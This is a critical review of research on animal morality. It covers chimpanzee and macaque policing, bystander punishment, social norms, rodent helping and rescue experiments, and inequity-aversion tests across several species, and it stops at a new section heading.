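The study compared three explanations for policing. If policing protects a male's rank, top males should break up fights between their male rivals. If it serves mating, they should break up fights between females, so that newcomers are less likely to leave. If it keeps the group stable, powerful animals of either sex should stop dangerous fights of all kinds, especially when relationships are unsettled. Ces and Dig policed fights of every kind, which counted against the mating explanation. But both were high-ranking males,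 and Dig tended to police fights between males more than other fights, so the researchers could not rule out the rank explanation and turned to records from three other zoos.

| Group | Social situation | Fights | Policed | Who intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossau | Unstable | 438 | 69 (15.8%) | Two top males |
| Basel | Unstable | 66 | 4 (6%) | Two top males |
| Arnhem, first period | Unstable | 376 | 10 (2.7%) | High-ranking males and females |
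| Arnhem, second period | Stable | 365 | 3 (0.8%) | High-ranking males and females, a rising young male |
| Chester, first period | Unstable | 4,000 | 7 (0.2%) | High-ranking females, a large mid-ranking male |
| Chester, second period | Stable | 256 | 0 | Nobody |

Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues conclude that policing mainly serves to keep the group stable. The involvement of females and reports on wild chimpanzees at Mahale and Gombe support this conclusion. The link between policing and unsettled times is weaker than it looks. At Chester's earlier rate, one would expect less than one case in 256 fights, so the zero there is uninformative, and the contrast at Arnhem is between only ten cases and three. Gossau's figure is high partly because it includes non-physical interventions. The Arnhem and Chester figures exclude these, and without them Gossau's would fall to about 8 per cent.

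Across all four zoos, chimpanzees policed 93 of roughly 5,500 fights, or under 2 per cent, and three-quarters of those cases came from one group. Policing usually works, but most chimpanzees never do it.

The motive is harder to establish. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues suggest "community concern", a wish to keep the group peaceful. They think it unlikely that powerful animals intervene just because they dislike noise, since noisy fights are common and policing is rare. But an animal that hates noise might still intervene only in the worst fights, and Ces and Dig preferred to stop fights with several participants. Whatever the motive, an impartial intervener stops the aggressor and the victim alike, and it could do so without any idea that one of them had behaved badly.

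### Bystanders who take sides

Punishment by a bystander comes closer to a verdict, because the bystander singles out one party. Gonzalez-Cabrera argues that such punishment is very rare in chimpanzees. In what he calls the largest observational study of it, outsiders intervened only 14 times in 175 observations, and four of those interventions were impartial.

The figures are correct, but what they describe is narrower than it appears. They come from the psychologist Malini Suchak and her colleagues, who studied 11 chimpanzees at Emory University's Yerkes primate centre. The animals could get food from a device only if two of them, or in later sessions three, pulled at the same time. Nobody assigned partners, and the whole group was free to come and go during the 94 one-hour sessions. The 175 "observations" are attempts by one chimpanzee to take food that another had worked for.

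Twelve of the 14 interventions followed aggression between the thief and the worker, and the other two followed a protest. No bystander intervened when a theft led to neither aggression nor protest. But aggression broke out in only about 16 of the 175 attempts, so it was not especially rare for bystanders to respond to fighting. In the most violent case, a thief hit a worker repeatedly and tried to pin her to the ground. One female tried to get between them, and three other chimpanzees threatened or hit the thief, including the top male, who hit it on the head. Since several animals could intervene in the same incident, the 14 interventions may come from fewer than 14 incidents.

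Emory University (2016) described all 14 interventions as third-party punishment, but the four impartial ones punished nobody. In nine of the other ten, the bystander sided with the worker against the thief. Suchak said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Do chimpanzees prefer cooperation to competition?* that the animals plainly felt freeloading was not appropriate.

Schmidt and Tomasello dispute that reading in a published reply, *How chimpanzees cooperate*. They argue that the bystander may have wanted the food for itself or may have been guarding its rank, and that it may not even have seen the theft. They also find no direct evidence that freeloaders behaved better afterwards. They consider the low rate consistent with laboratory tests, in which chimpanzees did not punish a thief on another's behalf.

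The objection about rank is strong, since a top male has his own reasons to subdue a violent group member. Wanting the food explains less, because it gives a bystander a reason to join in but no obvious reason to side with the worker nine times out of ten. The simplest explanation of the whole pattern may be that bystanders turned on whoever was being violent, usually the thief, who started most of the aggression. In that case they were responding to the attack rather than the theft. Suchak considers it an open question whether wild chimpanzees punish a group member that, for example, sits out a border patrol.

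Bystanders can also keep the peace by taking sides. *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* (Beisner and McCowan, 2013) reports on nearly 18,000 conflicts in seven large captive groups of rhesus macaques, a monkey with a strict hierarchy. Bystanders intervened more than 5,000 times. About half the interventions backed the higher-ranking fighter, which tends to confirm the existing order. The intervener was impartial in 440 cases, and in 781 it backed a lower-ranking animal unrelated to it.

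Monkey groups with more impartial intervention had fewer serious injuries, and groups with more support for unrelated underdogs had less severe aggression. Beisner and McCowan looked for ways that supporting underdogs benefited the intervener and mostly found none. Interveners did not use it to settle an uncertain rank, and outside the mating season it did not improve their chances of mating with the animal they had helped. It also carried little risk for high-ranking monkeys. Beisner and McCowan therefore propose counting it as policing.

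The study covered only seven groups, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Underdog support may calm a group, or monkeys may find it easier to support an underdog in a group that is already calm. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat impartiality as the mark of public-spirited behaviour. Someone who pulls a bully off a smaller child is taking sides, and most people would think better of that than of separating the two as if they were equally to blame. As far as anyone can tell, the monkeys lack the thought that the bully deserves it.

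### Telling a norm from a regularity

Copying makes it harder to tell a norm from a regularity in behaviour. In one experiment, researchers taught some groups of vervet monkeys to prefer blue maize and others to prefer pink. Infants picked up the preference of the group they were born into. Monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference switched to its colour, even though the colour they had preferred before was still available.

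A newcomer monkey that switches from pink food to the blue food the residents eat may be trying to fit in. It may also be copying them because it knows nothing about the local food, which is a sensible thing to do. Psychologists call this second kind of copying informational conformity. In normative conformity, an animal conforms because of how others treat those who do and those who don't. Both produce the same switch, so to tell them apart an observer would need to know what happens to a monkey that goes on eating the wrong colour. If the residents take no notice, the group has a local habit but no norm.

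The chimpanzees' cross-arm walk comes a little closer to providing that information. The females of one zoo group walk with their arms crossed, which makes walking less efficient, so the only apparent benefit to a newcomer of copying it is acceptance. Of two females who joined the group, one took up the walk soon after she arrived and the other did not, and the first later seemed better integrated. Two animals are too few to tell whether the residents rewarded her for the walk or whether she was the more sociable of the two, and so both copied her companions and made friends with them.

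Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, focus on this missing evidence. They adopt Westra and Andrews's definition of a social norm as a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community. Penalties can maintain the pattern, but so can company, status, or a mother's habit of nudging her young towards the usual way of doing things. Because researchers disagree about which mental processes underlie human norms, Andrews and colleagues propose to identify the patterns first and study the mental processes afterwards.

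Others accept only punishment by bystanders as adequate evidence of norms. Andrews and colleagues reply, fairly, that people maintain many norms without it. A guest who wears beachwear to a funeral, for example, may get only a few looks and fewer invitations. Their broader standard is still hard to meet. They describe the evidence for norms in animals as only suggestive, because for most of the proposed examples nobody has recorded what happens to animals that deviate.

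Observing a group after its supposed enforcers are gone can show whether they had been keeping order. Older bull elephants restrain aggressive younger males, and where culling removed the adults, the young males became abnormally aggressive. This is evidence of social maintenance, meaning that the older bulls had been keeping the peace. It does not show whether they were upholding a standard or merely dominating the younger males.

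The standard objection to this account is that its definition of a social norm is too loose if it includes the marching of Mormon crickets, which eat swarm-mates that stop. Andrews and colleagues accept that the marching counts. They prefer to start with a broad definition and then sort norms by the processes involved, using a scale they propose. At the bottom are patterns like the crickets' march, which arise from simple dispositions to eat and to avoid being eaten. Above these are habits learned through reward, then rules that an animal represents in some form, and finally rules that people put into words and argue about.

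This is a reasonable research strategy, and the word "norm" can be used this broadly. But "maintained" is ambiguous in the cricket case, because a pattern can persist through enforcement or just because departing from it is dangerous. A person who stops in the middle of a motorway is likely to be hit, and the danger keeps everyone else moving, but the drivers are not enforcing a rule against stopping. Similarly, the hungry crickets behind may attack one that stops simply because it is within reach. They would then be penalising stopping without responding to it as a departure from what crickets do.

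One could tighten the definition by requiring that others react to the deviation itself. That would exclude the crickets and keep the funeral guest, but it would also reintroduce the psychological questions that Westra and Andrews wanted to leave until later. It would also make many of the chimpanzee cases hard to classify. When the top male at Yerkes hit the thief on the head, he may have been reacting to the theft, the violence, the noise or a challenge to himself, since all four were present at once. To separate them, someone would have to vary one while holding the others fixed, which a person who only watches cannot do.

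## Experiments on whether animals help others in distress

In a laboratory, researchers can put one animal in trouble, give another the means to help, and change one feature of the situation at a time. They do this mainly to separate four possible motives. The helper may care about the other animal's welfare, want to end its own distress at the other's squeals or smell, want company, or be curious about a strange device or a companion that is behaving oddly. Any of these motives can lead an animal to open a door for another, but only the first is psychological altruism.

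### Going without food while another suffers

One of the oldest experiments in this field is weaker evidence of kindness than its reputation suggests. The psychologist Russell Church taught rats to press a lever for food, then gave electric shocks to a rat in the next cage. The first rat stopped pressing, a result that Scientific American's *Evidence Implies That Animals Feel Empathy* calls remarkable. But Church (1959), in *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, reported that the effect soon wore off in rats that had never been shocked. It was strong only in rats that had received six brief shocks, each following 30 seconds of shock to another rat. It was weaker in rats whose own shocks were unconnected with another rat's pain. If the rats were sympathising because they knew what a shock felt like, that connection should not have mattered. They seem mostly to have learned to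 treat another rat's pain as a warning.

In the early 1960s, the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues ran experiments in which rhesus monkeys could get food only by giving another monkey a shock. According to *The Evolution of Morality*, the monkeys often stayed hungry instead, and one took no food for twelve days. Monkeys that had felt the shock themselves were more likely to hold out. If the monkeys feared revenge, they might have spared high-ranking victims more often, but they did not. Still, a monkey might refuse because it cannot bear to watch, and the twelve days would then measure how unpleasant it found the sight.

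Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020) gave rats an easier choice. They found out which of two levers each rat preferred, then made that lever shock a neighbouring rat as well as deliver sugar pellets. Charron, Talbot and Plamondon (2025) report in *Exploring rodent prosociality* that both males and females shifted towards the harmless lever. The shift was weaker when the harmful lever gave three pellets and the harmless lever gave only one.

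An animal may also end another's distress because the distress disturbs it. Rice and Gainer (1962) hung a rat in a harness and let a second rat lower it by pressing a bar. They defined altruism as "behavior of one animal that relieves another animal's 'distress'", so a rat that pressed the bar counted as altruistic whatever its motive. A year later, J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley showed that rats will also press a bar to turn off white noise, which helps no other animal.

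### Freeing trapped and soaked rats

Curiosity and the wish for company are easier to test when the helper has to open a door. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues compared rats whose cagemate was in the restrainer with rats that found a toy rat or nothing inside. Another group had an empty restrainer and a free cagemate on the far side of a perforated screen. Sato, Tan and colleagues (2015) used a shallow pool instead of a restrainer in *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific*. A rat on dry ground could roll a door aside to let its soaked cagemate out. In a comparison condition, the cagemate behind the door was dry.

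| Experiment | Situation | Rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues | Cagemate in the restrainer | 23 of 30 |
| | Toy rat in the restrainer | 1 of 8 |
| | Empty restrainer | 2 of 20 |
| | Empty restrainer, free cagemate behind a screen | 2 of 12 |
| Sato and colleagues | Cagemate in water | 9 of 10 |
| | Cagemate on a dry floor | 1 of 8 |

The rats should have opened the empty restrainer if they merely liked pushing doors, or the door to a dry cagemate if they wanted company.

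The evidence on whether rats open the restrainer for company is more contested. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues moved the exit so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate arena. Nine rats that already knew how to open the door kept opening it for about four weeks, but stopped when the restrainer was empty. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, point to two other studies in which rats without that earlier experience did not keep opening the door. The nine may have learned to expect company and kept the habit. Such habits can last, since *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* describes rats that kept opening a restrainer after it was empty. But habit does not fully explain the results of Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*. They trained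 rats to open the door beforehand, and the rats still opened it faster and more often for a cagemate than when the restrainer was empty. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* also describes a water experiment in which rats pulled a chain to release a soaked rat into another chamber, although they could not meet it.

Nugroho and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the restrainer upsets rats at all. If the trapped rat is not distressed, its cagemate cannot be responding to its distress. Rats burrow, and a plastic tube resembles a tunnel. In one experiment they describe, rats spent ten minutes locked in a restrainer and then learned to press a lever to get back in. In their own experiment, rats that had been locked in a tube in four sessions still spent more time in and near it than chance would predict. These results make severe distress unlikely, but an animal can like a tunnel and still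 dislike being unable to leave it. The water experiments largely avoid the problem, because rats given a choice stayed out of the pool.

Other experimenters have changed the helper's state instead. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats on an anti-anxiety drug failed to free their cagemates but still opened a restrainer for chocolate, so they were able to open the door and still wanted treats. Anxiety seems to be part of what makes a rat help. This could reflect concern for the cagemate, but it fits at least as well with the rat trying to relieve its own distress.

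Chocolate also gives a rough measure of the motive's strength. When Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues offered nine rats one restrainer holding a cagemate and another holding five chocolate chips, the rats opened both about equally fast and left their cagemate 1.5 chips on average. Sato and colleagues gave rats a choice between a soaked cagemate and chocolate cereal. Five rats that had learned to open doors by helping went to the cagemate first in 78 per cent of trials, compared with 48 per cent for five that had learned with cereal. The second figure is no better than chance, but it is higher than their training alone would predict. Sato and colleagues conclude that the rats valued helping more than food. It is safer to conclude only that the two were about equally attractive to rats that were not hungry.

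### Mice with an unconscious companion

In 2025, several teams reported that mice respond to unconscious companions with something that looks like first aid. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a mouse first sniffs and grooms the motionless animal, then bites its mouth and pulls its tongue, and stops when the other mouse begins to move. According to ScienceAlert, the mice pulled out the tongue in half of cases, and in 80 per cent of cases they removed an object that the researchers had put in the mouth.

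Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* that ten anaesthetised mice with a companion got back on their feet sooner than nine that were alone. When the researchers pinched anaesthetised mice themselves, pinching the tongue sped up waking, but pinching a paw or the back did not.

The neuroscientist Peggy Mason, who worked on the trapped-rat experiment, accepts that the mice behave this way but thinks they are only curious. She tells Lambert (2025), in *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates*, that if she drops $20 in the street and someone picks it up, that person benefits, but she has not helped them. Sun and colleagues had tested for curiosity by repeating the encounter over five days. Interest in something new should fade, but the behaviour increased slightly. Mason replies that the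 mice may need longer to get used to the encounter. Her former co-author Ben-Ami Bartal disagrees in Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation* and sees evidence of an innate tendency to act for others.

Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, proposes posture as a simpler trigger. Sun and colleagues laid the unconscious and dead mice on their backs, and the other mice tended to both. The "sleeping" mice, which were also drugged, were laid on their bellies and got little attention. Mice seldom lie on their backs, so an exposed mouth that offers no resistance may be enough to prompt grooming, which could pull out the tongue or dislodge an object if the mouth is open. Laying unconscious mice on their bellies would test this. Cao and colleagues saw no rescue-like behaviour towards dead mice, and posture would not easily explain that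 if the dead mice lay the same way as the living ones.

Arakawa also points out that mice sometimes eat each other. If the tongue-pulling shows that mice want to save a life, then by the same reasoning the cannibalism shows that they want to kill.

### Concern or relief

None of these controls rules out the possibility that animals help in order to relieve their own distress. *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice* (2025) reports that mice become distressed near an anaesthetised mouse and that helping it reduces their stress. But this doesn't show that they help in order to feel better. A father is relieved when he finds his lost child, but that isn't why he was looking.

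Psychologists have separated the two motives in people by giving them an easy way to leave. In a 1981 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, students watched a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, and they could offer to take her place. When students were free to leave, most of those who felt little concern for her did so, while most of those who felt more concern offered to take her place.

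A rodent version would have to let the helper get away from the sight, sound and smell of the victim. Nugroho and colleagues describe a result that comes close. When researchers shut some rats in a cylinder so tight that they struggled, the free rats never pressed the lever and stayed away from the cylinder. An animal looking after its own comfort would do the same, although fear might also have overwhelmed any concern the free rats felt.

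### Chimpanzees, out-of-reach objects and food

Chimpanzees help readily in some experiments and not at all in others. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that three young chimpanzees raised by people often picked up an object that an adult was reaching for and handed it over. They rarely helped when the adult's problem was less obvious. Warneken and others then tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. These chimpanzees handed sticks to people they hardly knew, whether or not they got a reward. Some also unfastened a door so that another chimpanzee could get to food.

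Earlier food-giving tests had suggested the opposite. In 2005, Joan Silk and colleagues let 18 chimpanzees choose between an option that fed only themselves and one that also fed a chimpanzee in the next enclosure. The chooser gave up no food by feeding the other chimpanzee. Yet the chimpanzees chose to feed both no more often when another chimpanzee was there than when the enclosure was empty.

The difference may lie partly in how visible the need is. Someone reaching for a stick shows what they want, whereas a chimpanzee waiting beside an apparatus may show very little. Shinya Yamamoto and colleagues found that chimpanzees usually passed a tool to a partner only after the partner asked for it. Chimpanzees also compete over food, and one intent on its own share may pay no attention to what its neighbour gets. Some may not have understood the apparatus. When Victoria Horner and colleagues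 had seven females choose between coloured tokens instead, the females favoured the token that fed both the chooser and her partner.

These explanations make it less likely that the animals that failed to help were indifferent, but the successes don't prove concern. A chimpanzee raised by people has had plenty of practice at handing things over, and someone reaching for a stick is not in distress. Food-giving tests are also a poor way to rank species by kindness. Charron and colleagues describe a maze in which rats chose food for both themselves and a partner more often when the partner was real than when it was a toy, but few people would conclude that rats are kinder than chimpanzees.

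### Contagion, concern and perspective-taking

Researchers often call all of this empathy, but the word covers at least three capacities. *Emotional contagion* is coming to share another's feeling. Pisansky, Hanson and colleagues (2017), in *Oxytocin enhances observational fear in mice*, found that a mouse watching a familiar mouse in distress freezes and later tries to escape. *Concern* is wanting things to go better for the other animal, whether or not the helper is upset. *Perspective-taking* is working out what the other sees, wants or believes, which is as necessary for deceiving others as for caring for them.

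Sharing another animal's distress may lead to helping it. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, report that mice that came to share the stress of a cagemate in pain then groomed it and licked its injury. De Waal and the psychologist Stephanie Preston think the capacities involved in empathy are nested like Russian dolls, with contagion at the centre and perspective-taking in the outer layers. Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, object that one layer can be present without another. People with psychopathy can be very good at taking another's perspective, and an anaesthetist can see that a patient is afraid, and calm her, without feeling afraid himself.

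Newen and colleagues therefore describe each species by a profile with five dimensions. Three concern what an animal registers about another: its emotional state, its situation, and its thoughts and wishes. The other two concern how flexible the animal's response is and how closely it coordinates that response with the other animal. An animal can score high on one dimension without scoring high on the rest. The researchers conclude that rats have a variant of empathy, but not the full human kind. This fits the door-opening experiments, in which a rat has to register that its cagemate is in trouble and learn what to do, but does not have to work out what the cagemate thinks. A chimpanzee that hands over the right object seems to register the other's goal as well.

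The profile is more useful for comparing species than for settling the dispute about motives. In Newen and colleagues' example of human empathy, a man cooks his lonely neighbour her favourite meal, and one component is his wish to make things better for her. They replace that component with flexibility and coordination because they cannot measure a caring attitude in an animal that does not speak. This method is reasonable, but it leaves out what separates concern from relief. Their rat example also simplifies the experiment it comes from. Their hungry rat frees its cagemate before going for the chocolate, whereas the real rats opened both restrainers equally fast.

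### Helping some victims and not others

Rats seem to favour the strains they have lived with, whether or not these include their own. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* reports that rats freed cagemates and strangers of their own strain, but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain. Once they had lived with a rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped members of that strain but not of their own.

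The helper's strain may also matter. Sato and colleagues used Sprague–Dawley rats, but when other researchers gave the same task to 16 Wistar rats, none opened the door for a soaked cagemate.

Studies disagree about whether females help more than males. All six females in the trapped-rat experiment learned to open the door, compared with 17 of the 24 males. But Charron and colleagues describe a later version of the lever test in which females gave more shocks for food than males did. Scientific American reports that Sun's female mice sometimes tried to revive strangers, whereas Cao and colleagues found that female mice, but not males, did less for strangers than for cagemates. In *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice*, Tochon, Pagèze and colleagues (2026) found that normal females freed a cagemate in 70 per cent of trials and normal males in 48 per cent. However,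 the mice opened empty tubes about as often, and *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest* attributes such rescues to interest in the tube.

Partiality can also change with circumstances. *Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making* (Blumenthal, Kietzman and colleagues, 2025) reports that female mice that had lived alone for at least a week groomed strangers more if the strangers had just received shocks. Pisansky and colleagues gave male mice oxytocin, which made them respond to a stranger's distress.

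*The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* treats the preference for helping familiar partners as evidence against curiosity as the motive, since a rat that just enjoyed working the door would not care who was behind it. The preference is less help in determining whether the rat acts out of concern for its partner or to relieve its own distress, because distress also spreads more easily between animals that know each other.

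Concern can be real even when it is stronger for some individuals than for others. Most people would pull their own child out of a river first, and the models of kin selection and reciprocity predict this kind of bias. The bias matters more to whether rats follow a standard. The rule "free anyone who is trapped" would cover the unfamiliar strain. A narrower rule, "free your own kind", would fit the results better, and many human codes have been about as narrow. But a rat with no rule would behave the same way if it just felt more when a familiar kind of rat was in trouble. The difference might show in how other rats treated one that had left a companion trapped, but none of these experiments gave them the chance to respond.

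## Experiments on fairness, reciprocity and punishment in animals

An animal that holds others to a standard should object when they fall short of it. Experimenters have therefore rewarded animals unequally, or let one animal steal from another, and recorded whether the animals refused food, retaliated or later withheld a favour.

### Cucumber and grapes

Most tests of fairness in animals look for inequity aversion, a negative response to noticing that one's own share differs from another's. In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal put two brown capuchin monkeys in neighbouring compartments separated by mesh. The experimenter gave a monkey a small rock, then held out a hand and gave the monkey food for returning it. Capuchins readily trade a rock for a piece of cucumber, but they much prefer grapes.

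Five females took part in all four conditions. The monkey being tested always traded for cucumber, and the conditions differed only in what happened beside her. Duncan (2003) reports in *Yerkes study* how many trades the monkeys completed.

| Condition | What happened next door | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Partner traded a rock for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequality | Partner traded a rock for a grape | 60% |
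| Effort control | Partner got a grape for nothing | 20% |
| Food control | Experimenter put a grape in the empty compartment | 55% |

In about half of the refusals, the monkey would not hand back the rock. In the rest, she handed it back but would not eat the cucumber. Sometimes she threw the rock or the cucumber out of the chamber. Over two years of trading, these monkeys had failed to return the rock in fewer than 5% of trials.

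The experiment became famous because the females accepted only 60 per cent of trades when a partner ate grapes, down from 95 per cent. But they refused slightly more trades, 45 per cent, when the grapes were in view and the partner's compartment was empty. This is a problem for the fairness reading, because nobody was getting a better deal. The females may simply have found cucumber disappointing when they could see grapes.

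*Brosnan and de Waal reply* (2004) reports that refusals became more common during the session when a partner was eating the grapes, but rarer when no partner was present. This is some evidence that the partner mattered, especially since grapes were piling up in the empty compartment. But it comes from only five monkeys, and in the original analysis the rise in the inequality condition could easily have been chance.

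Refusing is also an odd way to object to inequality, because it widens the gap. The partner keeps her grape, and the monkey who throws away her cucumber has nothing. Economists use "inequity aversion" for a willingness to give up some of one's own reward to make outcomes more equal, and Brosnan and de Waal accept that their monkeys could not do this. They were looking for a precursor, a negative reaction to another animal getting a better reward. A refusal could still be a protest, but only the experimenter could have changed the rewards.

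### Disappointment with the food or the person

Critics of the fairness reading have proposed two explanations based on disappointment, neither of which depends on what the other animal gets. An animal that sees a grape may come to expect one, so that cucumber no longer appeals to it. Or it may be disappointed in the person for offering cucumber when they could have given it a grape.

Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017), in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, tested these explanations on nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. A chimpanzee took a tool out of an apparatus and then saw one piece of food land on a table and another disappear into a trap. It had to put the tool back in to reach the piece on the table. The preferred food landed first, on the table on the partner's side, and the chimpanzee being tested then always got the less preferred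 food.

A person handed out the food to some of the chimpanzees, and a machine handed it out to the others while the person stayed out of the room. Each chimpanzee had half its sessions with a partner and half without. If chimpanzees object to inequality, they should refuse food more often when a partner is present, whether a person or a machine hands it out. If they are only disappointed with the food, they should refuse it equally often in all four conditions. If they are disappointed in the person, they should refuse mainly when a person hands out the food, with or without a partner present.

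The chimpanzees refused food in 26.1 per cent of trials when a person distributed it and 2.4 per cent when a machine did. Having a partner present did not increase refusals. When the person distributed the food, the chimpanzees refused it more often alone than with a partner.

Engelmann and colleagues think it unlikely that the chimpanzees were bargaining, although a person, unlike a machine, might have relented. The animals hardly ever begged, and they threw the tool out of the room in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. Mostly they dropped it, or took it to a corner and sat down. Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023) reported similar results with monkeys in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*.

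The experiment is better evidence for disappointment in the person than against inequity aversion. Each chimpanzee met only one kind of distributor, so the main contrast is between two very small groups. Engelmann and colleagues also suggest that watching another chimpanzee eat makes a chimpanzee more competitive and less able to turn down food. If so, having a partner present would make refusals less common for reasons unrelated to fairness, which could hide a weak aversion to inequity.

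The disappointed chimpanzee still expects something of the person. In a 2017 statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, Engelmann calls such expectations an important step towards a human moral sense. They resemble the expectations that van Schaik and colleagues see in an infant's tantrum at weaning, and they have the same limitation, because the chimpanzee reacts only to how someone treats *it*.

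### The pooled evidence

Small experiments by different teams had produced different results, so Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, requested the raw data from 30 suitable papers and ended up with data from 23 studies. These cover 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, including apes, monkeys, parrots and crows. In every study, an animal accepted or refused an offer, usually by trading a token.

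Ritov and colleagues tested three predictions. The first is that animals refuse more often when a partner gets a better deal, meaning better food or the same food for less work. The second is that they refuse more often when better food is on display, whether or not a partner gets it. The third is that they refuse more often when a partner gets the better food than when the experimenter only shows it. The third prediction matters most because it isolates the effect of comparison with another animal.

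The table shows how much each situation multiplies the odds of a refusal, with the 95 per cent range in brackets. A value of 1 means no effect. If animals normally refuse one offer in ten, a value of 1.67 would raise that to about one in six.

| Situation | All species | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gets a better deal | 1.29 (0.97–1.72) | 0.93 (0.53–1.67) | 1.45 (0.75–2.66) |
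| Better food is on display | 1.67 (1.11–2.60) | 1.73 (0.96–3.40) | 2.66 (0.74–10.2) |
| Partner gets it, compared with display alone | 1.00 (0.68–1.41) | 0.92 (0.51–1.89) | 1.39 (0.86–2.29) |

Across all species, only displaying better food had a statistically significant effect. Once better food was on display, whether a partner got it made no difference on average. The original capuchin result therefore looks more like disappointment than fairness. Disappointment with the food can't be distinguished from disappointment in the person using these data, because only two of the studies used a machine instead of a person.

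Finding no evidence of an effect does not show that there is none. For capuchins, the third estimate comes from only 30 monkeys in three studies and is compatible with anything from a slight fall in the odds of refusal to more than a doubling. An average over many species could also hide an effect in one of them. Ritov and colleagues registered only the first of the three analyses in advance and added the other two later as exploratory tests.

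Ritov and colleagues left out seven of the 30 papers because they never received the data, but only one of the seven had reported inequity aversion. The designs they excluded on purpose matter more. These were experiments in which animals worked together, tests on whole groups, and choices between two divisions of food or between a fair and an unfair experimenter. They also excluded tasks that measured something other than a yes-or-no response, which removed the research on dogs.

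Some of the excluded work points the other way. *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* reports that, after cooperating, monkeys that got a smaller reward than their partner showed more aggression and signs of stress than monkeys that got the same reward. Fairness is most useful among animals that have just worked together, so this is a sensible place to look for it. But the monkeys could see the larger reward and may have expected to get it. In another excluded type of test, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2017) found that nine chimpanzees tried only to get as much as they could, whereas young children also avoided unequal shares.

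### Dogs and a box

In the usual experiment with dogs, an experimenter repeatedly asks two dogs in turn for a paw. Dogs do not seem to mind if the partner gets better food, but they stop giving the paw sooner if the partner gets food and they get none. To check that the dogs were not stopping just because they got no food, earlier researchers also tested each unrewarded dog alone. The experimenter moved a treat towards the partner's empty place and then put it back in the bowl. Dogs gave the paw for longer when alone, which seemed to show that the partner's reward had made them stop sooner.

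A dog that sees a treat waved at an empty place may think it could still get the treat. McGetrick, Peters and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs' responses in inequity paradigms* by replacing the partner dog with a cardboard box and putting the treats into it. The 20 dogs showed no inequity aversion overall. The researchers then looked at the ten dogs that had given up sooner beside a rewarded dog than beside an empty place. These ten gave the paw about as often beside the box as beside the rewarded dog, and less often beside the box than beside the empty place.

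The second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because McGetrick and colleagues had selected these dogs partly for persisting beside the empty place, and some of them probably persisted longer than they usually would in that condition. The similar results with the box and the dog are more informative, and a pilot study with 16 other dogs also found this similarity. McGetrick and colleagues do not conclude that dogs are indifferent to inequality. In other experiments, dogs kept further away from their partner after unequal treatment, which is hard to explain by hopes of a treat.

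### Six bonobos

Ritov and colleagues' data included only five bonobos. These came from a study that had pooled bonobos with chimpanzees and orangutans and found no inequity aversion. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed those data and ran two new experiments with six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo.

In the first experiment, each bonobo traded a plastic tube for carrot or apple while its partner got either the same food or a grape. Both foods were always in view, so the sight of grapes alone could not explain a difference. The bonobos refused in only 57 of 1,138 trials, but they refused more often when the partner was getting grapes. Adding the older data brought the total to nine bonobos and 2,027 trials, and the odds of completing a trade were 3.25 times as high with equal food as with unequal food. The older data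 alone also showed the effect when the bonobos were analyzed separately from the other apes.

A person handed out the food in that experiment, and the bonobos might have been disappointed in the person, so the second experiment repeated Engelmann's design. In 70 of 571 trials, the bonobos never took the tool. Radovanović and colleagues excluded these trials because the animals had not yet seen which food they would get. The remaining 501 trials included 45 refusals.

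The bonobos refused most often when a machine distributed the food and a partner got the better piece. Disappointment in a human distributor cannot explain that. But an animal that dislikes inequality should also refuse when a person creates it, and in the second experiment the bonobos did not refuse more often with a partner when a person distributed the food. This conflicts with the first experiment, where a person handed out the food and the bonobos did refuse more often with a partner. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation.

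Part of the answer may be that only three bonobos were tested with the apparatus. They had to repeat the sessions without a partner because the apparatus had not at first shown where the food on the empty side would go. To check that the result was stable, Radovanović and colleagues left out one pair of animals at a time, but this would not remove the influence of a single stubborn bonobo that belonged to several pairs. Bonobos are now the best candidates for inequity aversion among the apes, but the case for them depends mainly on the first experiment.

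### Chimpanzees and the ultimatum game

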